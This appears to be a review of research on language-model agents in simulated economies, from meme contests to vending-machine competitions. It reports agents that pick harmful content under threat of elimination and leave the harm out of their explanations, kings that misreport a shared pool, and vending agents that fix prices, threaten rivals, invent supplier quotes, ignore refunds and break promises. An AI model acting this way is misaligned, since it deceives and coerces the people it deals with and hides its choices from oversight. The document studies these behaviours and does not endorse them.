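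The researchers tested ten models on 98 events. In the high-pressure version, they raised the karma target, told agents they had been losing for several rounds, blamed them for it, and said that those who missed the target would be removed from the simulation. Every model picked harmful memes more often under this pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 rose from 39% to 61% and Mistral Small from 31% to 38%. Rates were already high without pressure, with Gemma3-12B picking a harmful meme 79% of the time.

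Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 of these "harmful" picks by hand and judged 152 to be genuinely harmful and the other 228 merely edgy. The increase under pressure is well supported, but the percentages overstate how often the agents chose something seriously wrong.

Two further experiments tried to find out which part of the pressure mattered, each with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B:

| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
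|---|---|---|
| Higher target alone | +9.3 points | −1.0 points |
| Elimination rule added to the higher target | a further 20.0 points | +9.2 points |
| Threatening language alone | not tested | −3.0 points |
| Instruction to maximise karma aggressively | not tested | −2.0 points |

The second experiment is more reliable because every condition used the same 33 events in the same order, with the same random draws for removing posts. Its 95% interval for the effect of the elimination rule runs from 1.0 to 17.3 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two experiments gave different results for the higher target, but the elimination rule had the largest effect in both, and it had an effect even when worded calmly.

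Another test makes it doubtful that the models gave up their ethical limits to save themselves. The researchers kept the events and the pressure but had the model advise a client instead of investing for itself. Harmful picks rose for all three models, by 9 points on average. An elimination rule may affect a model's choices because it defines missing the target as total failure, whoever bears the consequences. That would be a problem with how models pursue a task, and it would not require a wish to survive.

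The agents were also wrong about what would help them. Suppose a harmful meme and a funny one have the same base value b, and the agent posts each in the right community. The funny one earns 6b. The harmful one has a 30% chance of removal, which costs 4b, so its expected value is:

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

Harmful memes had slightly higher base values on average, but for every event the best harmful meme was worth less than the best funny one. Agents chose harmful memes at a similar rate from the first round to the last, so they do not seem to have learned the habit during the game or dropped it after losing. They probably assumed from the start that offensive content attracts attention, a common idea in human writing.

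In a tournament between all ten models, the three that picked the fewest harmful memes took the top three places. Agents picked a harmful meme 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal does not deter agents. But agents that post harmful memes more often also have more posts removed, so this comparison would look much the same even if each removal deterred agents slightly. Better evidence comes from a test in which they raised the chance of removal from 30% to 50% and told the agents, and harmful picks did not fall.

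Pressure also changed what the agents wrote about their choices. Without it, GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk every time it picked a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so only 43% of the time. The measure is crude, because it relies on a search for words such as "risky", "dark" and "offensive", and it agreed only moderately with other language models' judgements. Still, the models called 88% of 92 memes harmful when they saw them outside the game, but acknowledged harm for only 53% of them while playing under pressure. Someone who monitored these agents by reading their explanations would have missed many of the harmful choices.

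### Scarcity compared with other pressures

The games differ too much for their overall rates of bad behaviour to be comparable, but several of them changed one kind of pressure at a time:

| Pressure | Game | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many jobs | Energy Society | The smallest models survived every competitive run |
| Smaller biosphere | Sustainability game | The lie rate stayed at 65% to 70% |
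| Selfish newcomer | GovSim fishery, pasture and river | Fewer groups lasted the year, and shares became less equal |
| Selfish goal for everyone | Energy Society | Donations stopped and self-serving advice increased |
| Elimination rule | MemeEconomy | Harmful picks rose by about 9 points |

Scarcity alone did little in these comparisons. The sustainability game provides the more useful evidence about lying, because agents in half of its runs could see how much of the biosphere was left. When the biosphere was small, the agents who could see this fought less than those who couldn't, but misreported their plans about as often. All these agents had permission to lie, so scarcity might still increase lying among agents without it. The Energy Society provides even less evidence about taking, because the researchers did not offer sabotage in the runs with fewer jobs.

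Extreme need may be different, as R1's plans to steal suggest. But the robot in that one-day test was poor next to a neighbour with 100 units, and Chen and colleagues did not run the same test with equal shares of food. R1's plans could reflect hunger, inequality or the reminder that it was able to steal.

A threat of elimination is not enough by itself either. Agents in the Energy Society faced being shut down in every version but hardly ever sabotaged each other. The difference from MemeEconomy may be that sabotage meant giving up a day's earnings, while choosing a harmful meme took no more effort than choosing a funny one and looked like a quicker way to reach the target. If this is right, a threat makes agents more willing to use harmful means that already seem to work, but has much less effect when honest work is plainly the better option. Adding theft to the Energy Society, with and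 without the risk of being shut down, would test this.

The MemeEconomy result somewhat resembles the one in Gathering, where trained agents fired most when apples were scarce. But the Gathering agents had learned from the game which actions were rewarded, while the language models in MemeEconomy acted on an expectation they already had when the game began, and kept acting on it while it lost them money.

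## When one agent controls what others need, 2024 to 2026

In most of the scarcity games, including GovSim's fishery, all the agents had the same rights. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers also built simulations that focused on power rather than wealth, in which one agent could win or be given control over something the others needed, such as land, a shared pool or paid work.

No people played in any of these simulations. One study compares its agents with people who played a similar game in 2011, and another uses agents fitted to records of human play.

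### Robbers who became rulers

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would submit to a ruler. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government live in constant conflict and escape it by giving up their freedom to a sovereign in exchange for safety.

Nine agents, all running GPT-3.5, each start with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Every day, each agent chooses to farm, trade, rob another agent of food or land, or donate. A day of farming produces food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1.

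An agent facing a robber can resist or concede. If it resists, A's chance of beating B is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(B's strength − A's strength))

Strength varies so little that an agent one standard deviation above average would beat an average agent only 55% of the time. An agent that concedes to a robber enters a permanent contract in which the robber becomes its superior, may take any of its land or food, and should protect it from everyone else. If the superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates come under that agent too.

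All four baseline runs ended with everyone under one ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39% of actions before there was a single ruler to 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade offers from 13% to 23%, but no agent ever donated anything.

Much of this follows from the rules. Agents can't undo a concession, so the number of independent agents can fall but never rise. If agents keep conceding, even occasionally, they must all eventually come under one ruler. Subordinates also can't attack their superior or resist its demands, which removes some robberies and nearly all resistance.

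The prompt encouraged this behaviour by describing agents as self-centred and free of ethical restraints, suggesting robbery as an early source of food, and advising them to concede only after many defeats by the same opponent. Hunger probably wasn't the main reason for the early robberies, since an average day's farming on 10 units of land produced enough food for five days.

The agents' behaviour mostly affected how long this took. When they could remember only the previous day, they took more than 90 days on average to unite under a ruler, probably because they forgot their defeats. When the researchers restricted the model to its most probable responses, the agents only robbed and resisted, which delayed or prevented the emergence of a ruler. The study shows that submission can bring peace when the rules make submission permanent, but it is weak evidence that language models tend to choose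 a ruler.

### Bosses and kings

These robbery rates don't show how much a ruler takes from its subjects. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, measured this in a game much like GovSim's fishery. Four agents, all running the same model, share a pool of $120 for 12 months. In each month, an agent can take up to $30, and whatever remains then doubles, up to the limit of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. An agent's earnings for the month are:

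(what it takes) / 3 + (what remains after everyone has taken) / 4

Borah compared a game between equals with three games in which one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. A boss has the same $30 limit as its three workers. A king can take everything its three peasants leave. In the last version, the king also tells the peasants how much is in the pool, and can lie. Borah tested 11 models, with five runs of each model in each game:

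| Game | Runs that lasted 12 months, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Equals | 52 |
| Boss | 36 |
| King | 15 |
| King who can misreport the pool | 7 |

Until the last month, even a selfish king should leave enough money in the pool for it to refill. Suppose the peasants take $15 each and leave $75. The king earns 5 + 15 = 20 if it takes another $15, and the pool refills. Taking all $75 would earn it 25, but nobody would earn anything again.

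Kings running GPT-4o came close to this. They took moderate amounts for 11 months, then about $75 in the last, and explained that they no longer needed to consider the pool's future. Kings running GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what the peasants left and destroyed the pool immediately. One took $72 of the $78 available, reasoning that this left a reasonable amount to regrow. The published prompts include the rule that the pool doubles but not the $12 threshold, so the king may not have known that leaving $6 would end the game. It was still a poor choice, because groups running GPT-4o-mini earned $42 in total, compared with $953 for GPT-4o, and the kings ended up poor too.

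The peasants' fear of the king also did damage. Peasants running GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini often took as much as they could at the start, reasoning that the king would take whatever they left. Borah found that pools collapsed sooner when the king took a larger share of what remained (a correlation of −0.86 across the models), and concluded that the most powerful agent largely decides the outcome. But a king's share is also high when the peasants leave almost nothing, so the peasants may have started some of the collapses linked to a high king's share.

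Llama-3.3-70B failed in another way. Its peasants took a reasonable $15 each in the first month, and the king took $60. This left $15, which doubled to $30. The peasants then took $9 each, which left only $3.

Capping the leader's share made the pool last much longer. For the six models Borah analysed most closely, it lasted an average of 8.2 months under a boss and 4.5 under a king. Groups running GPT-5 always lasted the full year with a boss but never with a king. The boss took about $30 a month, and the workers limited themselves to about $9 each, which left enough for the pool to refill. At those amounts, the boss earns 25.75 a month and each worker 18.75. The boss still profited from moving last, but the cap kept it from draining the pool.

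Kings who could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 months, usually by understating it. The prompt encouraged this by stating that the announcement didn't need to be true and requesting the king's "strategy". Some kings lied without taking advantage of the peasants. One running o3 announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing. The ability to lie made earnings less equal, but Borah found no clear effect on how long the pool lasted when the king could already take everything.

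The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain these results. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost the same way when Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D".

Borah based the game on a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 19 groups of four people played one round with a king. The human kings took $18.16 on average, and GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in their first month. But the people had no later rounds to hold back for, so a better comparison is GPT-4o's last month, when its kings took about $75. That suggests people were more restrained, but it is hard to tell how much more. Borah reports that the human peasants left an average of only $13.41, and the kings could not have taken more than the peasants left, so the two figures can't both be right.

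### Elections for control of work

The rules gave Borah's kings their power. In Zhang and Shang (2026, *AI Agent Economics*), agents have to win an election, and the researchers varied whether the winner gets any real power.

Each simulated world has six agents with identical starting conditions and lasts up to 25 days. An agent starts with 38 units of energy and drops out when it has none left. Its energy at the end of a day is:

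E′ = max(0, E − 3 − 0.08q + W + T)

E is an agent's energy at the start, q is the number of times it calls its language model, W is what it earns from work, and T is what it receives from other agents minus what it gives them. The only work is solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three appear each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only the agent assigned to a puzzle can earn its reward. An agent that made an average number of calls and earned nothing would last about eight days. Agents can send messages, give each other energy, vote and run for office, but the researchers did not tell them how to treat each other.

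The main experiment compared two kinds of world. In Allocator worlds, the elected agent decided who got the puzzles. In Figurehead worlds, agents held the same elections, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang ran 12 worlds, three of each kind with GPT agents and three of each with DeepSeek agents.

They measured what they call economic differentiation, which is the average over all days of:

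0.5 × (Gini of puzzles assigned so far) + 0.5 × (Gini of current energy)

The result was 0.085 higher in Allocator worlds (0.122 for GPT and 0.047 for DeepSeek). To test whether this difference could be due to chance, the researchers considered all 400 ways of labelling three of each model's six worlds "Allocator". Only 10 of these labellings give a difference at least as large as the real one, so the exact p-value is 0.025. This only just met the threshold they had set in advance.

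Nearly all of the increase in inequality came from energy, whose Gini coefficient rose by 0.149, while the coefficient for assigned puzzles rose by only 0.020. Officeholders got more of the work when they could assign it themselves, but allocator worlds also had 2.7 fewer days on which puzzles went unassigned, and the longest period any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret. Agents that had dropped out counted as having zero energy, so the measure can rise simply because one agent outlives the others. The agents also lived mostly off their initial energy. Across all 12 worlds, they solved only 62 puzzles, which earned them 944 units, about a third of the 2,736 they had started with. With so few solved, a handful of puzzles could have had a large effect on the results.

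### Votes in exchange for work

Control over work gave candidates something to offer voters. Zhang and Shang counted a vote-for-access exchange only when a candidate asked for a vote in return for work, the other agent voted for that candidate, and the candidate won and assigned the promised work. Such exchanges happened three times in the six Allocator worlds and never in the Figurehead worlds, where winners had no work to assign.

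Winners occasionally broke their promises. In one world, agent A5 offered A4 a puzzle and first choice of category in return for A4's support. A5 won, gave the puzzles to A2, A6 and A1, and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". The researchers found only two clear breaches in 24 worlds. They did not count a promise as broken if the candidate lost or if the promise's conditions were not met.

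Three further experiments each changed one feature of the Allocator worlds. The first removed the instruction to survive, although agents still dropped out when they ran out of energy. The second replaced political terms with neutral symbols. In the third, energy was still displayed as a number, but running out had no effect.

| Worlds | Transfers of energy | Promises of work | Votes exchanged for work |
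|---|---|---|---|
| Allocator (6 worlds) | 52 | 10 | 3 |
| Figurehead (6) | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive (4) | 46 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral labels (4) | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy without consequences (4) | 1 | 36 | 5 |

When the researchers removed the survival instruction or the political labels, agents still gave energy to others who were about to run out and still competed for control of the work. They stopped trading votes for work in both cases, but these trades were already so rare that this could easily be chance.

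Removing the consequences of running out of energy had a much larger effect. Agents no longer needed energy and almost stopped giving it to each other, but they continued to compete for office and made many more promises of work. Some of the increase came from every agent in these worlds staying active for all 25 days, which gave them more elections to campaign in. The agents may also have treated energy as a score, since puzzles were still the only work available and they could still see their energy balances, so the result doesn't establish that they want power even when it is useless.

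GPT and DeepSeek agents also behaved very differently. In the Allocator worlds that the researchers matched with the third experiment, GPT agents made at least 39 of the 41 transfers. In the third experiment, DeepSeek agents made all five exchanges of votes for work. Zhang and Shang conclude that economic relations follow from the rights and consequences in a world, but the choice of model seems to strongly influence which relations appear.

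They also ran one world without puzzles, in which agents talked and held elections but never gave each other energy. The researchers interpret this as a sign that agents need productive work before they will trade. But these agents still had energy when they reached a separate limit on model calls and dropped out, so they had little reason to ask for more.

### Whether early wealth lasts

An agent that gets ahead might use its wealth to stay ahead. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) follows 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a neighbourhood of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents work shifts, buy food and can pay each other, and those that own businesses can set prices and pay wages. The researchers tracked every rupee and compared the agents' wealth rankings at the start and end using a rank correlation, which is 1 if no agent changes place and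 about 0 if the final order is unrelated to the first.

| Length | Runs | Rank correlation | Agents that moved to a different fifth of the ranking | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 |

If the final order were random, 80% of agents would move to a different fifth. The advantage of early wealth therefore lasted a long time but slowly faded. The 26-week figures come from a single run, so the evidence for the first 12 weeks is stronger.

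This persistence seems to come more from inactivity than from power. When the researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, the agents still had 96.7% of it about 13 days later. When they increased tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times but wages hardly changed. Businesses kept the gains without owners having to suppress wages or exclude rivals. Agents changed a price only about 18 times in a typical run of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that fixed initial prices may explain part of this.

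Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b increased movement between fifths of the ranking by 62% but lowered median wealth by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on wealth, although the researchers tested this with only six pairs of runs for each condition.

### Institutions that players can join

In the Junior High Game, wealth brings power directly because a richer player's tokens do more to help or harm others. Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026) added institutions to the game in *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*. Each institution is a player that follows a fixed script to collect fees, defend itself, punish attacks on its members, and give tokens back to society. It starts with no wealth, so it becomes powerful only if other players pay it.

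The 20 ordinary players are the agents that Skaggs and Crandall fitted to human play, modified so they can choose an institution. They aren't language models. The researchers started them with very unequal wealth (a Gini coefficient of 0.59) and let them learn which choices made them richer.

In one experiment, players could stay independent or join one of two institutions. One redistributed wealth by merit and was designed to reduce inequality, and the other returned tokens in proportion to the fees paid. About 70% of poor players chose the merit-based institution, while 56% of rich players chose the fee-based one. The merit-based institution had slightly more supporters overall but held only 3.8% of society's wealth, compared with 13.9% for the other. When the two came into conflict, supporters' wealth mattered more than their number, and the institution with richer members usually won.

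Even so, players did better with these institutions than without any. After 80 rounds, the Gini coefficient was 0.64 with them and 0.72 without. Poor players also found more partners to trade with, and rich players attacked others less.

The most popular institution was one that attacked non-members without provocation. When players could choose between it and an otherwise identical peaceful institution, 87% joined the aggressive one. Once the aggressive institution became strong, joining it was the safest option, much like paying for protection. Society then became richer than under any other pair of institutions the researchers tried, because the aggressive institution ran out of outsiders to attack.

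This good outcome depends on the institution's scripted behavior. It attacks only non-members and can't change its rules once everyone has joined. Borah's kings had no such restrictions, and many of them ruined the groups they ruled. Richards and colleagues also found that the aggressive institution failed to become strong when another institution was already in power, because the established one fought back when its members were attacked.

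Strong government helped only in some cases. When players started with equal wealth, the governments that produced the highest average wealth or the lowest inequality held almost no wealth themselves. When four of the 20 players were thieves, the best governments held between 27% and 31% of society's wealth, which they used to defeat the thieves before helping everyone else. A government designed to maximise its own wealth held almost half of society's wealth in both cases.

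### Rules that limited domination and rules that invited it

The clearest evidence favours a cap on what a powerful agent can take. Bosses and kings had the same information and both moved last, so comparing them isolates the effect of the cap better than the other studies isolate the effect of any single rule. A cap is also useful because many of the models were neither generous nor far-sighted, and it doesn't require the leader to be either.

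Elections are a less reliable safeguard. Zhang and Shang's agents voted repeatedly, but the winners still gave themselves more work. Elections worked better in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), which adds leaders to GovSim. Groups did best when they elected the leader whose policy they followed, and they most often chose agents that aimed to maximise the group's reward. Elections may therefore work better when voters can recognise such candidates than when candidates win by promising scarce work to their supporters.

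*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), another extension of GovSim, lets agents write and vote on their own rules, which can fine those who catch too much, move resources between agents or exile someone. Voting on rules raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when resources were plentiful, but made no difference when scarcity was fatal. It also lets a majority exclude others, so it could replace domination by one agent with domination by several.

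A rival power or a way to leave can also limit domination, but only if it exists before one agent becomes too strong. Submission in *Artificial Leviathan* was permanent, so subordinates could neither leave nor support a challenger. The aggressive institution allowed players to stay outside, but made doing so dangerous.

Letting one agent take as much as it wanted of a shared resource did the most damage, partly because the other agents then had a reason to take what they could first. Letting one agent control scarce work did less harm and even made allocation more reliable. But the designers, not the agents, created all these powers. They decided that a king could take everything or that an elected agent could assign work, though the agents sometimes had to compete for these positions.

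## Rival businesses run by language models, November 2025 to September 2026

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench Arena as the multiplayer version of Vending-Bench 2, in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business on its own. All the agents in the Arena start with the same money and rights, so an agent can gain power over a rival only through trade, agreements or threats. Several models fixed prices with their rivals, and some tried to control a rival's prices by using its need for stock. No people play either version, and the customers and suppliers are simulated.

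### Pricing algorithms before the Arena

Economists had already shown that programs can learn to keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set prices over and over in a simulated market. The programs learned by the same kind of trial and error as the Gathering agents, but kept their estimates in a table instead of a neural network. They could see each other's last price but had no way to communicate. The researchers measured the result as:

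Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the profit the programs made, πN is the profit under normal competition, and πM is the profit if they acted as a single monopoly. Δ is therefore 0 in a competitive market and 1 in a perfect cartel. Δ was usually between 0.7 and 0.9 with two sellers, and lower with three or four.

When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. This punishment made price cuts unprofitable, although nobody had programmed it. Economists call this tacit collusion because the programs never agreed to anything, but customers still pay the higher price.

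In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language-model agents in a similar market. The agents could write notes to themselves but not messages to each other. They reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, while Calvano's programs had needed hundreds of thousands. Small differences in the prompt also affected prices. Agents charged more when told not to undermine profitability than when told that a lower price usually sells more units.

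Agents in the Arena can email each other, so they can fix prices openly. Researchers can read the agents' agreements and compare them with what the agents did.

### How the business works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, and orders goods, which arrive at a storage site. The agent then moves them to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

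Some suppliers try to cheat the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or changing the offer once it shows interest. Even honest suppliers bargain hard, deliveries arrive late, and a reliable supplier may go out of business. Customers can ask for refunds at any time. Andon Labs added these complications after running real vending machines. It had also worked on a real office shop with Anthropic, which described the shop in *Project Vend* (2025).

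A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent generates 60 to 100 million tokens. The score is the money in the bank at the end, so unsold stock doesn't count. Andon Labs usually averages the score over five or six runs.

In the Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location as its rivals. Agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored separately. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

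Inc. Russia gives further details of the games that Andon Labs reported in July 2026. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. They could complain to management about a rival, but management never intervened. The agents could also break agreements with each other, as players can in Diplomacy.

### What a price agreement is worth

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one of these agreements, under which nobody would sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost them $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. Water sales at the machine run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 the next day. Sol then complained to the management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

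To see why an agent might do this, suppose that customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and that sellers with the same price share them equally. (The 90 bottles are invented, but the prices are from the game.)

- If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day.
- If one seller charges $2.14, it sells all 90 bottles and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, while the others earn nothing.
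- If this starts a price war that pushes the price down to $1.60, each seller earns 30 × $0.10 = $3 a day.

Let δ be how much a dollar tomorrow counts compared with a dollar today. If the game has no fixed end, keeping the agreement pays when:

19.50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 57.60 + 3δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of earning $19.50 every day, and the right side is the value of undercutting for one day and then earning $3 a day. The two are equal when δ = 38.10 / 54.60, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if the agent values a dollar tomorrow at about 70 cents or more today. An agent that wants the largest balance at the end of a year should value tomorrow's dollar almost as much as today's, so it has good reason to keep the agreement.

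But this depends on how harshly the others retaliate, and Opus 5 only matched the new price. If everyone had then stayed at $2.14, each seller would have earned $19.20 a day, 30 cents less than under the agreement. Undercutting would have brought in an extra $38.10 on the first day, and at 30 cents a day it would have taken 127 days to lose that gain. With such a mild response, keeping the agreement pays only if δ is above about 0.99. A cartel member therefore has a reason to threaten a price war to deter the others from undercutting.

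The agents also know when the year ends, which weakens any agreement, as a known final round did in Axelrod's first tournament. If a seller expects its rivals to keep the agreement to the end, it does best by undercutting them on the last day. It then earns $57.60 instead of $19.50 and has no future business to lose.

Rivals who expect this should undercut a day earlier, and a seller who expects that should undercut a day before them. If everyone reasons this way, the agreement fails on the first day, and each seller earns about $1,111 from bottles over the year instead of the $7,117.50 each would have earned by keeping the agreement throughout. The argument works only if every seller reasons all the way back to the first day and trusts the others to do the same, and the models in the Arena kept forming cartels despite it.

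### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8

Playing alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1 had struggled because it trusted suppliers too much. In one case, it paid a supplier that turned out to have closed.

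Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 played the Arena against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World, an unofficial Claude site. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

When GPT-5.2 ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 noted that it could profit from this and sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Opus 4.6 was exploiting GPT-5.2's dependence on it, although GPT-5.2 may still have been better off than with an empty machine. Sending rivals to bad suppliers is worse because it makes them poorer without offering them anything, and can also make them more dependent on the agent that misled them.

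Claude Opus 4.7 made more money alone, about $10,900, and treated suppliers and customers no better. It invented quotes from other suppliers during negotiations, as Opus 4.6 had done. It received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid all of its refunds and cited real prices to suppliers, yet it made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. It did, however, take part in price cartels.

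In May 2026, Andon Labs reported that three Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, had all shown deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, including forming cartels, lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Andon Labs found less price-fixing in their successor, Claude Opus 4.8, and none of the other behaviour.

Opus 4.8 was also a much worse shopkeeper. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It paid honest suppliers about twice as much, often left its machine mostly empty, and refused to lower the price of a Coke that nobody was buying. It finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Honesty does not seem to explain these failures, because an honest agent can still fill its machine. Opus 4.8 did better with a lower reasoning setting,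 possibly because its memory filled more slowly and it had to summarise its past less often.

When Opus 4.8 did fix prices, it first considered the risk that someone would report it. It then decided that the game allowed price coordination, agreed to a cartel, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price, and warned one that it would run out of money before Opus 4.8 did. Such threats are coercion in the sense used here, although Andon Labs did not class them as power-seeking.

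In other cases, Opus 4.8 refused to collude because it might be punished. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused because it considered collusion unethical. A count of cartels doesn't distinguish these refusals, but fear of punishment would give an agent little reason to refuse once it learned that nobody enforced the rules.

### Fable 5 and its dependent customer

Claude Fable 5 returned to some of the older behavior. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, while GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in an earlier round.

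In one instance, Fable 5 planned to sell stock to a competitor until the competitor depended on it, so that it could control the competitor's supplies and dictate its prices. This is closer to seeking power than charging a desperate rival 75% extra is, because control over supplies would let Fable 5 keep deciding what the competitor could do, while the markup brings in money only once. The control would only be as strong as the competitor's dependence, however, and the competitor could look for other suppliers, much as agents in Fruit Market ignored a trading post that was too far away.

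In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal even in a simulation, then later proposed it to a rival. It reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" and that, at worst, the rival would ignore the offer. At times it also reasoned that the customers were only simulated.

In some of Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If these were separate runs and both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Even accounting for the extra emails, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

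Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easy an act is to detect rather than how much harm it does. A less sinister possible explanation is that the model recognises insurance fraud more readily than price-fixing, because human writing nearly always presents insurance fraud as a crime but often discusses keeping prices up as ordinary business strategy. That wouldn't explain the runs in which Fable 5 had already called price-fixing illegal.

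None of this brought it success. Fable 5 finished last in the Arena and made less than Opus 4.7 in the solo game.

### Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena runs. Its rivals were Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proposed the $2.15 price floor.

Besides setting minimum prices, Opus 5 tried to divide the market so that each seller would sell different kinds of products. It also planned to break some of its promises by cutting prices on the most profitable items. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 was an unreliable partner, but these counts don't show how likely each agent was to keep a promise, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break.

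Opus 5 also went into wholesale, offering rivals discounts on stock only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them and threatening a price war if they refused. Opus 4.6 had profited from a rival's shortage, but Opus 5 tried to use its supplies to control rivals' prices. If a rival accepted, Opus 5 would earn money from the stock and face less competition at its own machine.

It also planned to open a second vending machine, although its job was to manage one. Its task was to make as much money as possible, and a second machine might have helped, so the plan doesn't show that it was seeking more resources than the task required.

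Opus 5 never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored requests from people who were due a refund. It also lied to suppliers, inventing cheaper offers from their competitors. TechFeed notes that these findings came days after Anthropic described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both could be accurate, since a model can deceive less than its predecessors across a broad range of tests and still lie in a long business game.

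### GPT-6 Astra and the September models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made about $15,500 on average in the solo game, far more than any earlier model, and told no lies, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

"Lie" has a narrow meaning here. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if:

- the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it could see) when it wrote the statement; or
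- its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

This is much stricter than the measure in the game about factories and the biosphere, where any difference between an announced attack and the next move counted as a lie. Under the stricter measure, a model that misremembers something isn't counted as lying. But the measure covers only false statements, so an agent could count as honest even if it ignored a customer, kept quiet about an extra delivery or later broke a promise it had meant to keep.

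Andon Labs tested three newer models in September 2026, giving each six solo runs and then putting all three in four Arena games. None of them formed a cartel. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time. Opus 5 had formed cartels in all six of its games, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. If cartels had been equally likely in all ten games, the chance of all six falling in Opus 5's games would be 1 in 210. But the two models faced different rivals, and at least one of Opus 5's was eager to propose a deal.

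All three new models lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had agreed with a distributor and sent them to a new supplier as the prices it had been paying. Based on its own estimate of the agreed prices, the false ones were about 21% lower, so a can of Coca-Cola listed at $0.95 had really cost about $1.20. It also claimed that the distributor had supplied it for months, when they had worked together for about three weeks.

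In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had already asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price, which could save the model 35 cents a can.

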